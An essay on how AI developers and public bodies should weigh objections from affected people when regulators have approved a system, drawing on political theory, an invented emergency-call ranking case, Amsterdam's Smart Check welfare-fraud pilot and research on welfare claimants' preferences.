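# How AI developers should weigh the preferences of affected people when governments judge deployment risks differently

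## Who is affected, who decides, and what makes a decision legitimate

The people exposed to a deployed AI system's risks may disagree with the authority that licenses it about whether those risks are acceptable. The developer then has to decide how much those people's objections should count against the state's permission. Political theorists have long debated the closely related questions of who should have a say in a decision and why anyone should accept the result, but they have mostly written about states rather than companies.

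In this invented example, a company has built software that analyzes the audio of emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. The national health regulator has approved it, and one county's ambulance service wants to start using it next month. In the trial, ambulances reached people in cardiac arrest two minutes sooner on average. But the software ranked callers with impaired speech, for example after a stroke, too low about twice as often as human dispatchers did. In a survey of the county's adults, 62% objected to its use. The company must decide whether to supply the software, withhold it or change it.

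### Who holds which power

The company controls what the software can do, what limits come with it and who may buy it. The ambulance service is the deployer, the body that uses the system, and it decides which calls go through the software and whether a dispatcher may overrule a ranking. (Sometimes one body both builds and runs a system.) The regulator, acting under a statute, can approve a product, attach conditions, refuse it or withdraw approval. The legislature wrote that statute and can rewrite it or ban the product. Courts mostly act only when someone brings a case. A judge can then quash an approval that exceeded the regulator's powers or award damages to an injured caller, but will rarely rule on whether ranking calls by machine is a good idea.

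The residents hold none of these powers directly, though they vote for the legislature and some of them could sue after an injury. They also can't leave as a dissatisfied customer can, because someone having a stroke won't compare dispatchers before calling. *Democracy and Proportionality*, a 2010 article by the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey, accepts that the option of leaving is a form of power. But it argues that this option can replace a say in the decision only in large anonymous groups, and only where the decision need not reflect people's interests in any complicated way.

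The regulator's approval permits the company to deploy but does not oblige it to. A duty to deploy would have to come from somewhere else, such as a contract with the ambulance service or a statute that compels supply. The company can therefore cite the approval to answer a charge that it broke the law, but the approval does not explain why it chose to deploy.

A company can lawfully do less than a permissive regulator allows because residents object, but it cannot lawfully exceed a strict regulator's limits, even if residents want it to. The moral argument for listening to residents may be the same in both cases.

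### Three kinds of legitimacy

People who must live with a lawful decision may still ask why they should accept it. A decision is democratically legitimate when they have reason to accept it because of how it was made and how the deciders answer for it. That reason also applies to people on the losing side, since otherwise no contested decision could be legitimate.

Scholars of the European Union, where voters are far removed from rule-makers, distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt and others added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*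 summarizes the three as participation by the people, results for the people, and consultation with the people.

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge the middle stage by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to outside groups. For them, accountability requires an official to provide information, a forum to discuss it, and somebody with the power to penalize misconduct. The criteria can conflict. A regulator that opens its hearings to everyone may hear mostly from vendors, and Schmidt and Wood warn that too many stakeholders of one kind, such as business, may do harm.

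The approval of the call-ranking software meets these standards only in part. The residents had little input, because several steps separate a vote for the legislature from a technical approval. The output is good for people in cardiac arrest but bad for callers with impaired speech. The throughput depends on facts that the survey cannot establish, such as whether the regulator published the error rates and whether it heard from anyone who had had a stroke.

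Many scholars assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results offset a lack of participation and popular consent excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood report that nobody makes the same allowance for procedure. An excellent process cannot compensate for bad results or a lack of participation, although a bad process can discredit both good results and participation. They write about government, but they note that others have applied the same terms to corporate responsibility in supply chains, and the point applies to companies too. A company that answers a hostile survey with a well-run consultation has improved its procedure, but its product may still work badly for some callers, and most residents may still not have agreed to it.

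Fair procedure cannot fully explain what makes a decision legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund observed that a coin toss treats everyone's preferences equally. Anyone who would rather vote than toss a coin must therefore expect something from voting besides fairness, presumably better decisions.

### Who should have a say

None of this settles who counts as "the people". Theorists call this the boundary problem, and each leading answer to it has difficulties when applied to the ambulance case.

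The all-affected principle, as Fung and Gray state it in their introduction to a volume of essays on the subject, holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in what significantly affects their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they hardly control. But it is hard to determine who counts as affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who decides. To avoid this circularity, he counted everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted the consequence that in principle virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything, though most of his critics did not. In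 the ambulance case, the principle clearly covers the residents. It also covers people in the next county, whose ambulances fill in when the local ones are busy, and, on a loose reading, the company's own shareholders.

The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to people bound by the decision-maker's rules, on the ground that self-government means having a part in making the rules one must obey. It can still include more people than its defenders expect. Tourists must obey local law, but hardly anyone thinks that those visiting during an election should vote. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, and that the principle would therefore give a great many foreigners a vote, at least on those laws.

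For AI, the more serious problem is the opposite one. On a strict reading, the regulator's approval binds only the company and the ambulance service, even though a stroke patient who phones for help may die as a result of it.

Goodin also explains why these disputes drew little attention for so long. He uses the example of Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, supposing that its authorities' actions neither affected nor bound anyone abroad. The people living nearby, the people affected and the people subject to the rules would then be the same, so a territorial electorate would satisfy every principle at once. Living close together mattered only as a proxy for how often, deeply, widely and certainly people's lives interact. That proxy no longer works when a company builds software in one country and sells it in another.

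Erman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, would keep both principles. A version of the all-affected principle would govern decisions in general, for the sake of fair procedure, and a version of the all-subjected principle would govern coercive decisions, for the sake of political autonomy. Under this division, the all-affected principle applies to a company's choice to deploy, since a company has no power to legislate.

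Both principles, as usually stated, sort people into those with a say and those without. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it matters more how much of a say each person has. Under their proportionality principle, a person's power over a decision should grow with her stake in it. Equal votes are a special case, right for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. People with no stake get no power, which is why residents of one town do not vote on another town's car parks. The principle also supports individual rights, because when only one person has a stake, as with her own thoughts and body, she alone decides.

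A stake here means an effect on someone's interests, understood as how well that person's life goes, so strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. Some of the 62% may be furious about the software but have almost nothing to lose by it, while a man recovering from a stroke may never have heard of it and have his life at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also refuse to give experts extra votes, because knowing more about how to reach a goal gives nobody the right to speak for other people's interests. Experts should influence decisions by persuading people. The company's engineers therefore get no additional say for understanding the software better than anyone in the county.

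The principle's weak point is that someone has to measure how large each stake is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that this requires a theory of justice that compares one person's situation with another's, and they offer the principle as a general direction rather than a ready-made method. One might object that if stakes were known so exactly, there would be nothing left to vote on. They answer this well by pointing out that a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which option that person prefers. But in the ambulance case, the company would probably measure the stakes itself, and its interest in selling the product could bias the result.

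Others doubt that any single principle is enough. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory, and argues that the literature has focused on who belongs to the deciding body while neglecting where its decisions apply and which issues it should take up. The question of where decisions apply matters here because the survey covered one county, while the approval covers the whole country. Anyone who reports that "most people object" has already chosen the county as the relevant unit.

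Valentini goes further in *Who Should Decide?* and rejects the search for a general principle. She points out that applicants for a university post are the people most affected by the appointment, yet it would be absurd to let them vote on it. She also describes her own position in 2016 as an Italian living in Britain, when she could vote in neither the American presidential election nor the Brexit referendum. She thought she had more at stake in the American election, but exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. She explains that including people like her was feasible in Britain, and that Britain seemed to be changing the terms on which they had come. Measuring how much she had at stake in each vote would not reveal these reasons. A resident who has relied all her life on a human dispatcher might have a similar complaint about the software, even if it works.

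Valentini separates the question of who decides from the question of how they should decide. Rejected suitors have no vote on a marriage, but a decent person takes their feelings into account. Similarly, the residents' interests can deserve the company's attention even if the residents have no right to make the decision.

### Representatives, and why a company is not one

Companies sometimes speak as though they were acting for the public. Political theory has two main models of acting for others. A delegate follows the instructions of the people they represent, while a trustee uses their own judgement on those people's behalf.

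In *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 on the day he was declared one of the city's members of Parliament, Burke argued that a representative should act as a trustee. He said that his voters' wishes should have great weight with him and that he should always put their interest before his own. But he also owed them his judgement, as well as his labour, and would betray them if he gave up that judgement to their opinion. The voters came to resent the way he used his independence, and in 1780, with no hope of winning, he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron.

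Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the standard modern treatment, argues that neither model is right alone. A representative must act in people's interest while remaining responsive to them, and when acting against their wishes, must explain to them how the decision serves their interest.

The company in the example fits neither model. The residents did not choose it, so their survey answers are not instructions. They also cannot dismiss it, and the threat of dismissal was what made Burke's independence tolerable. The company's directors answer to its owners, and its customer is the ambulance service. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow trustees for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as young children and future generations, but the trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of those people's interests. A company with a sale pending is unlikely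 to meet that standard. It can still give the explanation Pitkin demands, which is reasonable to ask of anyone who overrides other people's wishes about their own safety.

### Four things to do with a preference

If the company neither takes orders from the residents nor holds their trust, how should the objections of 62% of them affect its decision? A decision-maker can use a preference in at least four ways.

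1. Treat it as a veto. The objection settles the matter, and the company does not deploy, whatever the objectors' reasons.
2. Give it a weight. The objection counts against deployment, other things count for it, and enough of them can outweigh it.
3. Read it as evidence about harm. The objection matters for what it reveals about the software's effects, and matters no further.
4. Let it trigger delay and further procedure. The objection obliges the company to stop, investigate, explain or consult before anyone decides, and leaves the final answer open.

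Giving the residents a veto and giving their preferences weight both give them power over the outcome. Evidence bears on how the company should reason, in Valentini's sense, and anyone can supply it, whether or not they have a right to decide. Delay changes the procedure, so it mainly affects throughput legitimacy.

Changing one fact at a time shows how treating an objection as a veto differs from treating it as evidence. Suppose the company repairs the speech fault and an outside laboratory confirms the repair, but the same 62% still object. The veto would still stand, but the objection would lose most of its weight as evidence because the harm behind it is gone. Now suppose the fault remains, but only 40% object after an advertising campaign. A majority veto would lift, but the evidence would be as bad as before because advertising does nothing for a stroke patient's chances.

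More responses do not necessarily make stronger evidence. Twenty letters from people with impaired speech who tried the software and found that it could not recognize what they said should worry the company more than several thousand survey answers from residents who had read one alarming headline. John Dewey remarked that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches, and here that applies to people who have used the software. Treating preferences as evidence of harm is easy for a company to accept, because the company still makes the decision. But it is also easy to abuse, because a company that treats every objection only as a report of harm can dismiss any objection for which it finds no harm, including the objection that residents do not want a machine to decide who waits.

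Weighting preferences is a difficult compromise because someone has to choose the weights. If each objection counts the same, the company faces clear majority opposition. If preferences are weighted by stakes, most of the 62% count for little, and the main comparison is between people who will have a cardiac arrest and people who will call with slurred speech. Even then, the outcome depends on the arithmetic, as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model will show. A count of expressed preferences will also tend to miss the people with most to gain, because nobody knows yet who will have a cardiac arrest next year, so they don't know to speak up.

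A veto is hard to defend in this case because it protects the existing arrangement, which leaves these same people waiting two minutes longer. If every exposed person held a veto, hardly anything would be deployed. If a majority held it, people with little at stake could block a system that a minority badly needed, or approve one that put a minority in danger. A veto is most plausible when the harm falls on identifiable people and affects something they would ordinarily control alone, such as their bodies. A caller with impaired speech who insists on a human dispatcher for herself has a far better claim to a veto than a county majority that wants to decide for everyone.

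Delay avoids most of these difficulties. The company might hold the software back for three months, publish the error rates, let people with impaired speech test it, and have the ambulance service decide again. That would suit a case where the survey is the only evidence of what residents think, since people often answer differently once they have had balanced information and time to talk. But the people harmed by the wait would be those in cardiac arrest. A delay is also only for show if the company has already made up its mind. It needs an end date and a question to answer, because otherwise it becomes a veto that nobody has to defend.

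### Deference to government, or a duty to the people at risk

Behind the choice among these uses lies an older disagreement about what private firms are for.

One side holds that firms should defer to lawful government. Regulators answer to voters through the legislature, while companies answer to their owners. Regulators also have to consider everybody, including future heart patients who never attend a hearing. A company that withholds an approved product because objectors persuade it has made public policy without a mandate, and another company may be persuaded by uglier objections. Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine* that an executive who spends company money on social aims is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected officials. One of his examples was an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the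 law requires or the company's own interest justifies. The worry about unelected power applies equally to a firm that decides which lawful risks the public may take.

The other side holds that whoever puts people at risk has an obligation directly to them, which a government's permission cannot remove. Negligence law in many countries takes roughly this approach, since complying with a regulator's standard helps a defendant but often does not end the case. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights that goes beyond obeying national law and does not depend on whether states meet their own obligations. Valentini offers a philosophical basis for this view, arguing that people's rights are, at least to some extent, independent of what any collective procedure decides.

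Each position has weaknesses. Deference works best when the state has ordered or forbidden something. When the state has only permitted it, the company has no order to follow and must also argue that approval settles whether the risk is acceptable. That argument is weaker if the regulator never considered callers with impaired speech, and weaker still if the people at risk cannot vote in the country that granted the approval. Even for people who can vote there, it is disputed whether winning an election settles such questions. The separate duty leaves the company to judge what it owes, and its commercial interest will usually favour the cheaper answer. That duty is also to protect people, not to obey them, so a company that repaired the speech fault might have done all it owed to callers with impaired speech while 62% of the county still objected.

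In practice, the two sides can agree on much. A deferential company can pass the stroke patients' letters to the regulator and wait for a reply, and a company that believes in a separate duty can deploy against a majority's wishes when the objections rest on a mistake. The two disagree when the regulator has weighed the same evidence as the company and approved the software, but the people who bear the risk still object. The deferential company then considers the question settled, while the other still has to ask what it could say to the caller its software ranked last.

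## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the recipients who opposed it

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city was both developer and deployer, so the body that put people at risk was also their local government. In March 2022 a council representing welfare recipients advised the city to stop, but the city continued for another twenty months.

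The people affected were everyone who applied for welfare in Amsterdam, where about 35,000 people were receiving it by the end of 2024. A caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, quotes him as saying that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

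Dutch recipients had reason to be wary of algorithms. The national government had used one to create risk profiles of parents who claimed child care benefits, and over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

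### How Smart Check worked

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find real errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that each year the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate effect for each variable and adds the effects together. Officials could therefore see how much each variable contributed to a score, which is impossible with most machine-learning models. Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model marked any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

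Three employees then took part in the decision, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register. One checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, decided whether to pay.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. This caused problems later because the people investigated, whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, did not represent all applicants. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they screened. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, also warned that a model trained on past decisions would reproduce their biases.

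The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the model's effects on human rights. By the standards of throughput legitimacy, this process was far more careful than the one most such systems go through.

### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered it discriminatory to use year of birth as a risk factor. It also called processing so much personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications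 were fraudulent, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables from the model and used fewer variables overall, but it did not reconsider whether to proceed. Of the four uses of a preference set out earlier, it chose to treat the objection as evidence of harm. It acted on the parts that a data scientist could fix by removing variables, which did not address the complaint about democratic control.

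Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He thought the group had "too much emotion" and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, agreed that the members had distrusted the plan from the start. A decision-maker might reasonably give less weight to an objection that no evidence could change. But someone who thinks the city should not profile welfare applicants at all has no reason to change her mind when the profiling becomes more accurate.

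It is harder to know whether the council spoke for recipients in general. Nobody had elected its members to vote on algorithms, and people who join such bodies may distrust the city more than most. The limited other research suggests they were not unusual. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, reviews this research and reports deep distrust of municipalities' predictive models among recipients. It also finds that recipients have almost no influence over which data officials collect about them.

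Amsterdam's elected city council had little more say. Its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city could cite experts' approval, but neither the recipients nor the council had agreed to the project.

### Why most flagged applicants may be honest

A hypothetical example illustrates the council's point about the 3%. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Of 1,000 applications, 30 are fraudulent, and the model flags 24 of them. It also flags 97 of the 970 honest ones. That makes 121 flagged applicants, about four in five of whom are innocent. The model classifies about 90% of all applications correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because honest applicants far outnumber fraudulent ones.

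The city could answer that Smart Check was meant to find applications with significant errors, including innocent mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud. If one application in five contained such an error, two-thirds of the applications the same model flagged would have contained one.

The same arithmetic applies to human screening. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and 3% of applicants are committing fraud, even caseworkers who never missed a fraud would flag four honest people for every three dishonest ones. The low rate of fraud is a reason to treat flagged applicants gently, whoever flags them. It is an argument against the algorithm in particular if the algorithm flags more people than caseworkers do, or if officials trust its flags more than caseworkers' flags. The city tried to prevent such overtrust with training and work instructions, and the pilot would show whether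 the algorithm flagged more people.

### The tests and the reweighting

In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were mistaken. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

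How biased a model looks depends on the measure used. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical analysis behind the joint investigation, compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
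| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On most of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The results differ by measure because investigators judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. As long as that share differs between the groups, no model that sometimes flags people wrongly can produce equal results for both groups on all four measures.

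Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because this spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Suppose it had brought that share to 15% for both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, while the model still flagged 35% of Dutch applicants and 53% of non-Dutch applicants. About 43% of the flags on Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, compared with 28% for non-Dutch applicants, a wider gap than before. Someone has to decide which group should bear more of the mistakes, and data scientists have no special authority to decide this.

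To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. As a result, the model learned a weaker link between suspicion and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

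On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. The model still disadvantaged men, and its bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Such biases become harder to detect as the groups get smaller.

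### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the city's register, while Lighthouse Reports puts its live phase between June and August. This time, applicants whom the model flagged could be investigated.

The journalists and the city describe the results differently. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview of the investigation, calls the pilot "both biased and ineffective".

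The account on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, but the journalists' is better supported. The journalists published their method and data, and they could explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half of the cases it was trained on deserved investigation, so a threshold set on those cases was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have easily fixed this. But the journalists depended on the city to run their tests, because data protection law prevented it from handing over individual records. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. And because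 the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

The city may have been fair to call the results on bias "inconclusive." Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22% more women than men, but the difference is 16 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. A pilot of this size could not show whether the model discriminated against women, so it could not show that the city had kept its promise to prevent discrimination.

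The team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city says on openresearch.amsterdam that citizen participation played a crucial role in the project. Participation did shape the design, since the council's advice changed the variables, but the city stopped because of the test results. Groot Wassink explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept using the model against the recipients' advice. The recipients got the outcome they wanted because their prediction about discrimination looked plausible, and the city never had to give weight to their view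 that it should not run such an experiment at all.

The Participation Council ended before the final vote. In January 2024 the city council repealed the rules that had established it, as the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) records. The official explanation, which did not mention Smart Check, was that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. Until a replacement was ready, the city would consult organizations that represent recipients.

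### The bias of the caseworkers

While preparing the model, the city also tested its human process for bias, which governments rarely do. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. The model disadvantaged the same groups in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to a process that was also biased. "It's a bit like no decision," he told the reporters. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

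This is good reason to doubt that stopping Smart Check ended the discrimination. The city knew how to measure its caseworkers' errors but had tried to correct only the model's. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from about spring 2024, lists a second employee's check on every decision and a voluntary course on prejudice among the safeguards. It contains only a note that a reference to the Smart Check findings might follow.

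The reply is a weaker argument for keeping the model, because the pilot had not shown that Smart Check was better than the biased process it would replace. The comparison did not trouble Van der Vliet, who said her group had always maintained that the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the duty to document every change in a recipient's circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The city had framed the choice as one between a biased model and biased caseworkers, but the recipients would have included other options.

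### How recipients and other people differ

The opposition in Amsterdam came from a small council and some advocates. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain a related question: how many more wrongful rejections would they accept in return for a faster decision on a welfare claim?

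In their first study, 987 Americans, about 20% of them welfare claimants, considered 36 combinations of speed and error. The AI program decided between one and six weeks faster than a public servant, who took eight weeks, but wrongly rejected between 5% and 30% more claims. For each combination, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest were asked to answer as a member of the other group would.

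Participants accepted, on average, 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

Participants in the first study may not have tried very hard to guess accurately, so in the second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, Dong and colleagues paid participants three pence for every estimate that came within five points of the other group's average. They also recruited almost equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The gap between the groups was nearly the same as in the first study, at 5.7 points. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points despite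 the payment, while claimants' estimates of non-claimants' willingness were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess detectably better.

The British study also tested a common remedy by telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. (*Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, mentions a slight increase in trust, which the paper does not report.) Amsterdam had relied on human checks to make Smart Check acceptable, and this result gives some reason to doubt that such assurances make a system more acceptable to claimants.

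In the third study, 800 Americans chose repeatedly between two AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, which suggests that claimants don't dislike welfare AI because they fear its mistakes more. But claimants gave only about half as much weight to speed, and non-claimants who answered on their behalf overestimated how much speed mattered to them. A government that promotes welfare AI mainly as a way to shorten the wait may be making the same mistake.

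These findings don't measure opinion about Smart Check, which was meant to find errors in applications rather than speed up decisions. The participants came from an online panel and judged hypothetical programs. The gap was a modest six points on a 100-point scale, and many claimants were more favourable to AI than many non-claimants. The finding about prediction matters more for Amsterdam because it casts doubt on a habit common among officials, imagining themselves in the recipients' place and acting on what they imagine.

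### What an average hides

Mengchen Dong, the study's lead author, warned policy-makers in a statement published by the Max Planck Society against treating the average view as if everyone concerned shared it. Claimants made up a fifth of the American sample, and their average differed from that of non-claimants by 5.9 points. The overall average was therefore only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that adjusted its system to the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who do not claim benefits.

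The problem is easier to see when the disagreement is larger. In a hypothetical city where 20% of residents receive welfare, 60% of non-recipients but only 30% of recipients support an algorithm like Smart Check. Overall support is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. The mayor can truthfully say that most residents support the algorithm, even though 70% of the people it would screen do not.

The proportionality principle would give recipients more influence because they have more at stake. If each recipient counts five times, the 80 non-recipients in every 100 residents still count as 80, but the 20 recipients count as 100. Support falls to (80 × 60% + 100 × 30%) ÷ 180, or about 43%, which is no longer a majority.

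People's preferences are the same in both calculations. The vote is tied when a recipient counts for exactly twice as much as anyone else, and the result reverses at any higher weight. Officials would therefore need to know only whether a recipient has more than twice as much at stake, which is far easier to judge than whether the right weight is five or eight.

In Amsterdam, it seems clear that welfare applicants had more than twice as much at stake as other residents, even though most applicants would never face an investigation. The projected saving of €2.4 million a year came to less than €3 for each of the city's more than 900,000 residents. An applicant under investigation could have an official visit her home and could wait longer for the money she lives on.

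Weighting still misses some of the people with the most to gain. Like the future heart patients in the ambulance example, the 125 people whom the city hoped to keep out of debt collection could not have known to speak up. Treating recipients as one group is also a mistake, because averaging their preferences can hide what migrant women want, just as averaging all residents' preferences hides what recipients want.

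### Who may set the weights

Whoever chooses the weights can choose the outcome, especially if they have already seen the survey results. A mayor who wants the algorithm could argue for giving recipients' answers a weight of 1.5, while an opponent could argue for a weight of 3.

The department that built the model is a poor choice to make this decision, since it had spent years on the project and expected to save money with it. Recipients know their own stakes best, but they would be ruling on a question that affects their own interests, as would the taxpayers on the other side. An outside panel of experts would have neither group's interest, but it would be judging whose losses matter most without voters being able to remove it.

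That leaves the elected city council to set the weights. Most of its voters are not recipients, and Dong's results suggest that such people misjudge what recipients want even when they try to get it right. The council should therefore not guess. It could ask recipients how much money and time they lose to an investigation and how much distress it causes them, then set the weights in a public vote before anyone surveys support for the algorithm. It could also publish the point at which the result would reverse, so that residents could see how much depended on the council's choice. The politicians would still be answerable for the weights.

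A city also should not settle every question by weighing preferences. If a model unlawfully discriminates against an applicant, support from everyone else does not make it lawful. Weighted preferences can help the city choose among systems that respect people's rights, but the city still has to check whether each system respects them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act classes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. A future Smart Check would almost certainly fall into this class, since it would build profiles of individual applicants. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The body must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, and what specific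 harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. It must then report the results to a supervisory authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval.

The affected groups appear mainly in recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Legislators wrote there that deployers "could involve" representatives of groups likely to be affected, along with independent experts and civil society organizations. The word "could" makes this involvement optional, and a recital helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty of its own.

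Amsterdam had done nearly all of this before the Act existed. It had assessed the effects on human rights, arranged for human oversight and consulted representatives of the people it meant to screen. Article 27 might have required the city to record earlier which groups could be harmed, and doing so might have led it to notice that parents were among them. But the city would not have had to follow the Participation Council's advice, or even explain to the council why it was going ahead.

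These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, European cities remain bound by the General Data Protection Regulation, which is firmer than recital 96 in one respect. Article 35 requires an organization that assesses the risks of processing personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", but lets the organization decide what to do with those views.

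## San Francisco's robotaxis, approved by the state over the city's objections

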